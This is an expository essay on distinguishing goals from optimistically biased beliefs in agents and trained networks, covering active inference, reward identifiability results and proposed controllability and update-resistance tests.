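# Telling goals from optimistic beliefs in trained networks: the controllability and update-resistance tests

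## How can a goal and a belief look the same inside a network?

People ordinarily explain behaviour by citing beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how someone would like them to be. Explaining an action takes both. For example, a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some in the cupboard. Economists make the same division when they model choices using probabilities and utilities, and engineers make it when they give a planning program a model of its surroundings and a separate reward to collect.

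Some theories of mind and some machine-learning methods do not separate goals from beliefs. They represent a goal as a prediction that the wanted outcome will occur. The best known is active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed over about two decades. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) gives the example of an agent that predicts it is drinking coffee. The prediction conflicts with its empty hand, so the agent searches until a hot cup removes the conflict. The prediction functions as a desire. Expressed as a number, however, it is a probability for a good outcome that exceeds what the evidence supports, which is also the definition of an optimistically biased belief. Someone who greatly underestimates the divorce rate has a belief of that kind. An investigator who found such a number inside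 a machine could not tell from the number alone whether it was a goal or a mistake.

### The parts of an active-inference agent

An active-inference agent carries a generative model, an internal probability model of how states of the world arise and produce observations. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write its simplest form as P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s), where s is a hidden state of the world, which the agent cannot see directly, and o is what it observes. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, give the example of a heat source, where the temperature is the hidden state and the feeling of warmth is the observation. Perception means running the model backwards, from the warmth to the most likely temperature.

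To act, the agent also needs policies, which here are sequences of actions such as "go to the cue, then turn left". In the standard discrete version, where time moves in steps and states come from a finite list, modellers specify the rest of the agent with four arrays of numbers, A to D. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* illustrates the arrays with a small maze. The subject starts in the middle, a reward is likely in either the left or the right arm, and a cue at a fourth location reveals which.

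| Array | What it holds | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each state | In the arm that the cue favours, a reward turns up with high probability p and fails to turn up with probability 1 − p |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | Moving left puts the subject in the left arm and has no effect on which arm is the good one |
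| C | How much the agent prefers each observation | A strong preference for the reward, a strong dislike of an empty arm |
| D | The probability of each state at the outset | The subject is in the middle and does not know which arm is the good one |

A, B and D describe the world, and experience can correct them. The learning rule that Da Costa and colleagues give for A essentially counts how often each observation accompanies each state. C describes the agent's goals. *Simulating Emotions* defines its contents as "prior preferences over outcomes". The phrase seems odd at first because "prior" is the statistician's word for a probability held before the evidence comes in.

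### A goal in the form of probabilities

A goal can be written as a probability distribution that gives wanted outcomes high probability, called a preference prior. Suppose that having coffee is worth 2 units of utility to an agent and having none is worth 0. The softmax function, σ, turns these utilities into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, which gives coffee a probability of 0.88 and no coffee 0.12. Sajid and colleagues write this as P(o) = σ(U(o)). Only the differences between utilities affect the result, so utilities of 12 and 10 would produce the same distribution. A stronger preference makes the distribution sharper. With utilities of 5 and 0, coffee gets a probability of 0.99.

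Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, treat this sharpness as a design choice and compare "soft" and "hard" goals in agents that navigate a grid. Agents given a chain of intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how the grid worked. An agent's preferences can therefore shape its beliefs, at least by influencing where it goes and looks.

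Modellers put goals in this form so that the agent can compare them with its forecasts. It scores each policy π by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

G(π) = D_KL[ Q(o | π) ‖ P(o) ] + E_Q(s | π)[ H[ P(o | s) ] ]

The term before the plus sign is the risk. Q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy, and P(o) is the preference prior. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the preference and is zero when they match. The remaining term is the ambiguity, which is the average entropy, H, of the agent's observations in the states the policy leads to. Minimising it favours moves such as switching on a light in the dark. Da Costa and colleagues compute the policy probabilities by applying a softmax to the negative scores, Q(π) = σ(−G(π)).

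Suppose the coffee drinker from the earlier example gets coffee nine times in ten by going to the kitchen and one time in ten by staying on the sofa. The agent can always see whether it has coffee, so the ambiguity is zero. With a preference prior of 0.88 for coffee and 0.12 for no coffee, the risk is about 0.002 for the kitchen and 1.60 for the sofa, and the agent goes to the kitchen with a probability of about 0.83. The risk term compares two probability distributions over the same observations, and nothing in their format marks one as a forecast and the other as a goal.

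Active inference is closely related to a machine learning approach called control as inference. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) follows earlier work by Millidge and colleagues in identifying the main difference as how reward enters the generative model. Active inference uses a prior over outcomes, whereas control as inference adds a variable that represents success and computes which actions are probable assuming the program succeeds.

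### Stubborn predictions and separate preferences

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the literature on the predictive brain contains two theories that its readers, and often its proponents, treat as one.

One design uses optimistic priors, and predictions are its only kind of state. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. Likewise, a hungry animal looks for food because it expects a full stomach. The design works only if the prediction persists despite contrary evidence, because the agent could also remove the error by accepting that the arm is down. Its defenders explain this persistence by precision, the confidence attached to a prediction or an observation, which determines how far evidence moves a belief. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation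 by Friston and colleagues in which the agent first watched the correct sequence of movements without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it made the world match the sequence it had learned to expect.

The other is a separate-preference design, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues and which is the agent with the four arrays above. Its beliefs about how the world works are in A and B. Its preferences are in C and only help to rank policies. (Some variants, such as generalised free energy, fold the preferences back into the agent's beliefs about the future.) Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It explores, finds only blue and learns to expect blue everywhere, but C still favours red, so what it believes differs from what it wants, as happens in creatures with desires.

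Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief ought to change, but if a desire doesn't match, the world ought to change. Michael Smith recast this distinction in terms of what each state disposes its owner to do. In the separate-preference design, the array that holds a quantity determines its direction of fit. In the optimistic-prior design, the direction depends on precision, so the same prediction behaves as a belief when the evidence outweighs it and as a goal when it outweighs the evidence.

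Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think a single state cannot serve as both a belief and a desire. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a person's brain cannot use one state to register that her hand is by her side and also that she wants it around a mug. Defenders of the single-state view reply that the brain gives less weight to incoming evidence during a movement. But people watch their own hands as they reach and correct course midway, which is hard to do while discounting that evidence. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, where people can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel driven to take it.

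Friston and his supporters see the merging of goals and beliefs as the attraction of active inference. In a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston hold that an active inference agent has "an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences". On this view, preferring a course of action means believing something about what one will do and encounter. They concede that this looks strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues write openly of an "optimism bias" in the agent's model. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, argues that desires emerge as webs of prior beliefs, and Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the dichotomy of belief and desire unnecessary. The merger lets one principle cover perception, movement and choice, and even Yon and colleagues grant that it extends to bacteria and birch trees. Smith, Ramstead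 and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, are conciliatory, arguing that although the mathematics has no term named desire, it has terms that encode what an agent desires and how strongly.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "belief". In Bayesian statistics any probability distribution over states counts as a belief, and Junker and colleagues point out that a belief in that sense can have either direction of fit. That seems right, so how a distribution is used is better evidence of whether it is a goal than what it is called. Storing preferences separately from beliefs doesn't settle whether they are goals either. Junker and colleagues discuss a model in which the agent learns its preference array, C, much as it learns A, by counting what it encounters. If it encounters obstacles more often than the goal, it comes to prefer obstacles. Its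 preferences follow the evidence about as closely as its beliefs do, even though they are stored in their own array.

### Representations in a trained network

Anyone who builds an active-inference agent can read its preferences directly from the array C, but a neural network has no arrays labelled in this way. Training adjusts its many weights until the outputs score well, and whatever the network has come to predict or pursue is spread across those weights. For each input, the weights produce a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A representation is a pattern in those activations that varies with some feature of the world or the task and that later layers use. Researchers often look for representations as directions in activation space.

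Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from the network's activations. For example, if a network moves a character through a maze game, they could record its activations at thousands of moments, note each time whether the character later reached the exit, and fit a probe that predicts the result from the activations alone. If the probe also works on fresh games, the information is present in the network. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers turn to steering, in which they add a vector to the activations and observe how the output changes. The vector is often the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of inputs.

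Suppose that on a set of new levels the probe reads a 90% chance of escape, but the character escapes only 60% of the time, and the probe itself is not at fault. The network may be overestimating the chance of escape, or the pattern may be a target that the network uses to rank its moves, something like C. Steering may not distinguish between these two explanations. A push along the same direction could send the character towards the exit because the network now computes its moves as if the way were clear, or because it now gives the exit more weight.

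### Two proposed tests

A forecast's skew is its shift toward wanted outcomes, relative to an accurate forecast. How the skew behaves might determine whether it counts as a goal or a biased belief. Under the controllability test, a skew counts as a goal if it affects only outcomes that the agent can influence and disappears from forecasts that take the action as given. Under the update-resistance test, a skew counts as a goal if it persists despite evidence that the outcome is not occurring, and as a biased belief if that evidence corrects it.

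Both ideas fit the separate-preference design well. In that design, the forecast for a given policy depends on A, B and D, not C. The agent in the blue world shows the resistance to evidence. Both ideas fit the optimistic-prior design less well, because a very precise prediction will resist evidence whether or not we would call it a goal. An agent can also have preferences about its own beliefs. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) extends C to cover these preferences, which allows for an agent that keeps a false belief because it prefers to hold it.

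Telling a goal from a belief matters in practice because the two call for different repairs when an agent behaves unexpectedly. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for describing agency in AI systems, lists both mis-specified beliefs and unusual preferences among the possible sources of such behaviour. Evidence corrects a mistaken belief, but more evidence of blue will not stop the red-seeking agent from seeking red. To stop it, someone has to change C, or whatever plays the role of C in a trained network, perhaps by training on a different objective or editing the network directly. An engineer who mistakes a goal for a false belief and supplies more data may even make matters worse, because the data improve A and B, and the agent then pursues the same goal with a more accurate model of its environment.

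## Why can behaviour alone not separate a preference from an optimistic belief?

An agent's choices depend on the probability it assigns to an outcome multiplied by the value it places on that outcome, and an observer can often recover only the product. An engineer who only watches what the agent does therefore often can't tell whether to correct its beliefs or change its goals.

### Two agents and a prize

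Suppose an agent can take a sure option worth 1 or gamble on a prize and get nothing if it loses. The true chance of winning is 0.25. An eager agent knows this and values the prize at 6. An optimistic agent thinks the chance is 0.75 and values the prize at 2. Both value the gamble at 1.5 and take it. Raising the value of the sure option doesn't separate them, because both switch to it once it is worth more than 1.5.

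| | Eager agent | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own probability of winning | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value of the prize | 6 | 2 |
| Score of the gamble | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score at stated odds of 0.25, if it accepts them | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An experimenter can tell the two agents apart by asking each to forecast its chance of winning when nothing depends on the answer. The eager agent gives 0.25 and the optimistic agent gives 0.75. The experimenter could also offer the same prize with a stated 0.25 chance of winning. The eager agent would still gamble, but the optimistic agent would now value the gamble at 0.5 and take the sure option.

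That second method works only if the optimistic agent accepts the stated odds. If it thinks it is lucky, it will keep gambling as long as it believes its chance of winning is above 0.5. An observer who assumed it had accepted the odds would then conclude that it valued the prize at more than 4, over twice the real figure.

A similar trade-off appears in models that combine habits and utilities in one formula. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) studies agents with limited capacity to process information. Such an agent chooses action a in situation w with a probability proportional to q(a)e^(βU(a, w)), where q is its prior tendency to take the action, U is utility and β sets how closely it follows utility. With two actions and β set to 1, an agent with no prior tendency towards either action and a utility advantage of 1.1 for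 one picks that one about 75% of the time. So does an agent that values both equally but has a 75% prior tendency towards one. The prior here covers actions, so it is more like a habit than a belief about outcomes. A preference prior can cause the same confusion, since it also expresses value as a probability.

### The complete class theorem

A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, relates such rules to priors. In its simplest form, it assumes a finite number of states and a given loss function, which specifies how bad each action is in each state. Every admissible rule then minimises the expected loss under some prior over the states. (With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further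 conditions and may have to include limits of such rules.) Admissible behaviour can therefore always be interpreted as the rational behaviour of someone with a suitable prior.

The theorem holds the loss function fixed, but changing the losses can also offset a change in the prior. After observing x, the agent picks the action a that minimises the sum, over states θ, of π(θ)P(x | θ)L(θ, a), where π is the prior and L the loss. Multiplying the losses in one state by nine and dividing that state's prior weight by nine leaves every choice unchanged.

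For example, one prospector thinks a riverbank has a 0.1 chance of holding gold and minds missing gold nine times as much as digging for nothing. Another thinks the chance is 0.5 and minds the two mistakes equally. Both take a soil sample, and both dig exactly when the sample is more probable with gold than without. They agree after every possible sample, so their responses to samples don't reveal which one is the optimist. Evidence that tells them apart has to bear on what the optimist has wrong, which here is how often riverbanks hold gold. A long record of past digs would do that. If one bank in ten had held gold, the optimist would lower 0.5 to about 0.1 and would then dig only when the sample was more than nine times as probable with gold as without. The other prospector would carry on as before.

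*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* cites Wald's theorem when arguing that biases can be rational. It describes the optimism bias as a cost function that favours seized opportunities over missed ones, and treats that cost function as a belief. The trade-off makes this easy to do, but a cost and a belief are still different things, because the two prospectors give different forecasts.

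Leonard Savage proved that, under strong assumptions, an agent's preferences determine a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes. The theorem requires a ranking of all possible actions and rationality axioms that most current AI systems violate. It also assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state where it occurs, so that an experimenter can attach the same prize to different events and compare the agent's bets. This is hard to arrange for the prospectors, because a prospector can miss gold only where there is some. It is also hard when an agent's goal is for some event to happen, because the prize and the event are then the same thing.

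### Agents of unknown rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases. Even if an observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and the agent's policy π, for every policy and every reward function there is a planner for which p(R) = π, because p can produce π whatever the reward is. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner can therefore attribute any goal to the agent, and watching it in more environments need not help.

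Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and would behave the same way whatever its reward was. In another, it is perfectly greedy and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. A sensible explanation can also be reversed to give one of about the same length, in which the agent hates everything it appears to want and plans to get as little of what it likes as possible. These results assume a programming language in which such constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

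They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. Optimism is a fairly mild case, since an optimist may plan competently with the wrong probabilities. Assuming competent planning rules out the mirror image but not the other two absurd explanations, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that wants nothing or that is rewarded for behaving in exactly that way. It also doesn't separate the eager agent from the optimistic one, since both plan competently and make the same choice.

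### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and most of its methods assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and its counterpart in economics, and explain why researchers need such an assumption. By their count, in a world with ten states and two actions, an agent's policy supplies only 10 independent numbers from which to estimate the 211 that describe its rewards, its beliefs about what its actions do and its discount rate.

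One of the reward functions they discuss fits the agent's behaviour whatever the agent believes, however optimistic those beliefs are. Suppose the agent picks actions by a softmax, so that better actions are more probable, and its reward for taking action a in state s is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that it takes that action in that state. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. It also gives every state a value of zero, so the agent's beliefs about where its actions lead make no difference to its choices.

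Assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate narrows the range of possible rewards but still leaves more than one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour still determines the reward only up to a "potential". Adding a potential gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent next acts, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

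Observing behaviour in more environments helps identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which the behaviour of two agents with the same reward, but different dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) or discounting, determines that reward up to a constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the experimenter chooses the environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the dynamics most informative about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. These methods all assume that the agent plans with the dynamics it actually faces. An agent that carries its optimism from one environment to the next violates this assumption, as does the optimistic gambler who ignores the stated odds.

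### Estimating rewards and mistaken beliefs together

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow for people who are wrong about what their actions do. They first estimate a person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, then use those beliefs to infer the rewards in new tasks. A single training task isn't enough, because the fitted beliefs might be that every action leads to the best possible state. Such extreme optimism would account for whatever the person did. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain behaviour towards different goals.

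The researchers tested the belief-learning step on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred a slower version of the game's physics, under which their play made more sense. When the researchers used this model to translate the players' inputs into the effects they seemed to intend, the players succeeded more often. This is decent evidence that the model captured something about the players' beliefs, although nobody can check it against those beliefs directly.

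In a simulated grid world, where the researchers knew the true rewards, the two-step method recovered them accurately from misguided behaviour. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. This second method was a variant of the algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). Reddy and colleagues point out that the original experiments with that algorithm constrained the agent's beliefs to match the real dynamics.

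Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an agent's rewards and its beliefs about dynamics from the same demonstrations. They warn that without some constraint, the method cannot separate "truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics", so they add a prior that favours accurate beliefs, with an adjustable weight. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robot tasks, but those comparisons measure how well the learned policy performs, not whether the method divided the behaviour correctly between reward and belief. With a heavy weight on accuracy, the method will tend to attribute an optimist's behaviour to its rewards, because the prior has already largely ruled out optimism. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for groups of interacting agents, estimates beliefs first and leaves joint inference of beliefs and rewards to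 future work.

### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

An observer who knows an agent's goal can learn a good deal about its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning a game. The researchers could reasonably set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but they also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

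Richens and colleagues generalise the idea. An observer who knows any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can work out the third, at least under suitable conditions. They study agents that accept goals as instructions and infer probabilities from how the agents choose between two incompatible goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more local version that examines one transition at a time.

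Their procedure can be adapted to the prize. An experimenter asks the agent to choose between aiming for exactly r wins in nine draws and aiming for exactly r + 1, raising r from zero. The eager agent first chooses the smaller number at r = 2, and the optimistic agent at r = 7. The agent's probability of a win is estimated as (r + 0.5)/(9 + 1), which gives 0.25 and 0.75. The value of the prize doesn't affect the estimate because success counts the same whichever target the agent picks.

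Lu and colleagues prove that for an agent that handles such goals perfectly, nine trials bring the estimate to within 0.05 of the true probability. This guarantee doesn't cover the optimistic agent, because that agent isn't competent. However, Richens and colleagues show that their own algorithm recovers an agent's subjective model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, even if the model is wrong.

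Both results have limits. According to Lu and colleagues, behaviour determines a transition only where the agent performs well on goals that isolate it. Elsewhere, a wrong model can fit the same policy. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing about transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that act at random or see only part of their surroundings. But if every state looks the same to the agent and its goals concern only what it observes, its choices reveal nothing about the transitions.

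A more basic limit is that the observer must know what the agent is trying to do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states this condition in its example of an agent that reveals its world model by choosing between two treatments. A trained network may have goals of its own and only partly adopt the ones an experimenter assigns.

Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict how it will respond to something new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Another drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models that make the same predictions for all the earlier data now rank the treatments differently. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the AI might expect one treatment to do up to 0.8 better than the other or up to 0.4 worse. To find out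 which treatment the AI would choose, an experimenter has to try the intervention.

### What a test has to add to choices

A test for optimism therefore needs more than the agent's ordinary choices. The most direct addition is to ask the agent for a forecast, provided it has no stake in what it reports. If it has a stake, the forecast is another action, and an answer of 0.75 may reflect what the agent wants its listener to think. An experimenter can also vary how much control the agent has over the outcome and see whether its forecasts change with it.

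Another option is to change the evidence. Suppose the optimistic agent holds its estimate of 0.75 as firmly as if it had seen 15 wins in 20 draws. It then watches 100 more draws, and 25 of them win. Its estimate falls to 40/120, or 0.33, so the gamble is worth only 0.67 to it and it takes the sure option, while the eager agent goes on gambling. But if the optimist had been as confident as if it had seen 750 wins in 1,000 draws, its estimate would fall only to 0.70 and it would go on gambling too.

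Inspecting the agent's internals might distinguish a preference from an optimistic belief if the network stores the probability and the value separately, but it may not. A network trained only to rank its options could store the score of 1.5 without ever computing 0.25 × 6 or 0.75 × 2, and then there would be no separate belief or preference to find. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan, so their theorem doesn't rule out such a network.

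## Does a goal skew only the forecasts the agent can influence?

A goal changes what an agent does, so it can change an accurate forecast only of things the agent's actions affect. Someone who wants a lamp on can reasonably expect light because they will turn it on, but wanting dry weather gives them no reason to expect it. The controllability test relies on this difference.

To state the test precisely, let z be a variable inside the agent, such as an entry in the preference array C or a direction in a network's activations. Let a be an action and o an outcome that the agent wants. The agent's forecast is an average over the actions it might take:

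P(o | z) = Σ_a P(a | z) P(o | a, z)

The variable z can enter this formula in two places. If z is a goal, it changes P(a | z), the probability of each action, but not the forecast given an action, so P(o | a, z) = P(o | a). If z is a biased belief, it changes P(o | a, z), even for outcomes that no action affects.

If no action affects o, P(o | a) is the same for every action, so averaging over actions gives the same forecast whatever the agent's goal. If actions do affect o, changing the goal can move the forecast by at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of P(o | a).

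The test compares forecasts made on the same evidence, with actions that the experimenter sets. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella when it sees dark clouds. An experimenter who only observed the agent would see umbrellas and rain together, and might conclude that rain depends on the umbrella. Choosing the action by coin toss prevents this mistake, and psychologists do something similar when they compare free choices with forced ones. The condition on P(o | a, z) also means that z carries no information about o once the action is known. A training method for sequence models called Dichotomy of Control imposes a similar constraint.

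### A lamp and the weather

Suppose a faulty switch lights a lamp with probability 0.95 when set to on and 0.05 when set to off. If the wire is disconnected, the lamp is on half the time, whether the switch is on or off. Suppose also that tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.6.

One agent has a goal and accurate beliefs. It wants the lamp on and sets the switch to on 98% of the time. Another agent has biased beliefs and no goal. It sets the switch at random and multiplies the odds of every good outcome by 4. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Dry weather has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by 4 gives 6, which is a probability of 0.86.)

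| Outcome | True probability | Goal-only agent's forecast | Biased agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, agent sets the switch | 0.93 for the goal-only agent, 0.50 for the biased agent | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Lamp on, experimenter sets the switch to on | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Lamp on, experimenter sets the switch to off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Lamp on, wire disconnected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
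| Dry weather | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The goal-only agent's 0.93 is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05. The biased agent uses each setting half the time, so its 0.58 is the average of 0.99 and 0.17.

The goal-only agent's forecast of 0.93 is accurate. The agent nearly always turns its lamp on, and its forecast accounts for this. Over a thousand trials, the lamp would be on about 932 times. The biased agent's forecast of 0.58 is too high, since its lamp is on only half the time. An investigator who looked only at the top row and took 0.50 as neutral would wrongly conclude that the goal-only agent was much more optimistic than the biased one.

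An agent that has a goal but no optimistic beliefs makes accurate forecasts, even about outcomes it can influence. Its goal skews those forecasts only in the sense that they differ from the ones an agent without the goal would accurately make, since the two agents would act differently. A forecast should therefore be compared with what happens when this particular agent acts. An investigator who uses an average agent as the baseline will mistake the agent's prediction of its own behavior for optimism.

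The table also shows why odds are a better measure than probabilities. The biased agent's forecast is only 0.08 too high for its own lamp, compared with 0.26 for the weather and 0.30 for the disconnected lamp. Its bias is no weaker for its own lamp, but the same change in odds shifts probabilities near 0 or 1 by less. Once the experimenter sets the switch, the agent inflates the odds by a factor of 4 in every case.

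An agent can have both a goal and a bias. For example, an agent that picks "on" 98% of the time and also multiplies the odds by 4 would forecast 0.97 for its lamp, 0.80 for the disconnected lamp and 0.86 for dry weather. The test therefore has to apply to variables rather than whole agents. If an experimenter could change the goal and the bias separately, changing the goal would alter only what the agent does, while changing the bias would alter what it expects from each action.

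Agents can also be wrong about their own behavior. Suppose an agent expects to set the switch to on 98% of the time but does so only 70% of the time. It forecasts a 93% chance that its lamp will be on, but the lamp is on only 68% of the time. This error is a false belief about how reliably the agent acts, but the test would count it as a goal because it affects only the lamp and disappears once someone tells the agent the switch's position. To catch it, an experimenter has to compare the actions the agent predicts with the ones it takes.

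### Wants without influence

The goal-only agent forecasts a 0.60 chance of dry weather whether it wants sunshine, wants rain or doesn't care. An investigator therefore can't infer what the agent wants from an accurate forecast of something it can't control. With the disconnected lamp, the investigator can easily reconnect the wire and see where the agent sets the switch. With the weather, the investigator can offer only a substitute, such as a choice between two towns with different chances of rain. That choice would show where the agent prefers to be, which isn't quite the same as what weather it prefers.

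The optimistic-prior design causes a different problem, because an agent's goals are themselves predictions. If such an agent "wants" dry weather, it predicts dry weather, so its forecast is skewed and the variable counts as a biased belief. That is arguably right, since the prediction can't lead to any action that would bring about dry weather. The lamp is a harder case because the prediction of light does make the agent turn the switch on, as a goal would. But if the agent still predicts light after the experimenter has fixed the switch at off, its goal will also count as a biased belief.

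### Mistakes about control

If the experimenter cuts the wire without telling the goal-only agent, the agent will keep forecasting 0.93 for a lamp that is on half the time. A skewed forecast for an outcome the agent cannot influence is supposed to indicate a biased belief, but this agent is wrong only about the wiring. Conversely, an agent that hasn't discovered what the switch does will forecast 0.50 for a lamp it could control, so its forecast won't show that it wants light.

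Both cases arise because the agent's forecasts depend on the control it believes it has, while the experimenter is thinking of the control the agent actually has. The experimenter can fix this by asking the agent what it expects from each setting of the switch, and by running the test only after the agent has had a chance to learn the wiring. The goal-only agent would lower its forecast to 0.50 if it were told about the cut wire.

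Some agents keep overestimating their influence even when they could know better, which psychologists call an illusion of control. A gambler who thinks a careful throw makes sixes more likely will expect too many of them from his own throws but forecast other people's throws and the weather accurately. His forecasts are skewed only for outcomes he thinks he can control, so he appears to have a goal and no bias. Fixing the action exposes the error, because he still expects too many sixes when he knows exactly which throw he will make.

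The experimenter has to ask for the agent's forecast after the coin flip that sets the switch, and then compare it with how often the lamp is on at that setting. Suppose the agent believes a disconnected switch still works, so it expects light with probability 0.95 when the switch is on and 0.05 when it is off. Before the flip, its forecast averages 0.50, which happens to be right, so asking then would not reveal the false belief.

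Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, simulated learners that estimated the value of a situation from the rewards that tended to follow it. Realistic learners weighted each possibility by its probability, "action optimists" assumed control over their own actions, and "outcome optimists" assumed control over the results of those actions.

Suppose a safe option pays 1, while a gamble pays 4 one time in ten and otherwise loses 1, for an average loss of 0.5. An action optimist, which is sure only of its own actions, values this choice at 1 because it can take the safe option. An outcome optimist, which is sure of the outcome, values it at 4 and gambles. In the simulations, the outcome optimists became persistent gamblers and the action optimists did not. Outcome optimism is an error in P(o | a, z), whereas action optimism concerns P(a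 | z) and may be accurate if the agent acts as it expects to.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

A forecast can change the chance of the thing it predicts. For example, a charity might announce its probability of reaching a fundraising target. If it announces 0.9, donors join in and it succeeds nine times in ten, but if it announces 0.1, they stay away and it succeeds only one time in ten. A variable that makes the charity announce 0.9 instead of 0.1 changes P(o | a, z) with the fundraising plan held fixed, so it would count as a biased belief. But both forecasts are accurate, and the charity may have chosen the higher one because it wants the money.

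The experimenter can deal with this by holding the announcement fixed, like any other action, or by collecting the forecast in secret. Neither helps if the forecaster's own confidence affects the outcome, as when it steadies a tennis player's serve. Then the experimenter would need to measure how often the serve goes in at each level of confidence and judge the player's forecasts against those rates.

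### Changing what the actions do

The test so far needs a forecast, and many systems don't provide one. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, suggest a test that uses only behaviour, observed under different conditions. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size for a pipe blocks it as well as a plug would, but the rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

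The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it goes left instead.

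Further changes to the experiment show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding even to changes in where the cheese is, so its earlier responses depended on what its choice would bring about. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as one of the agent's objectives if changes to it still alter the agent's policy after the experimenter has cut off the variable's downstream effects.

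The same method separates the two lamp agents without asking either for a forecast. If the experimenter rewires the switch so that the off position lights the lamp, the goal-only agent will learn to set it to off, while the biased agent will keep choosing at random. But an agent with both a goal and a bias would also adapt, so adaptation is evidence of a goal but not evidence against a bias. The method also wouldn't separate the eager gambler from the optimistic one, since both want the prize and would change their bets if the game changed.

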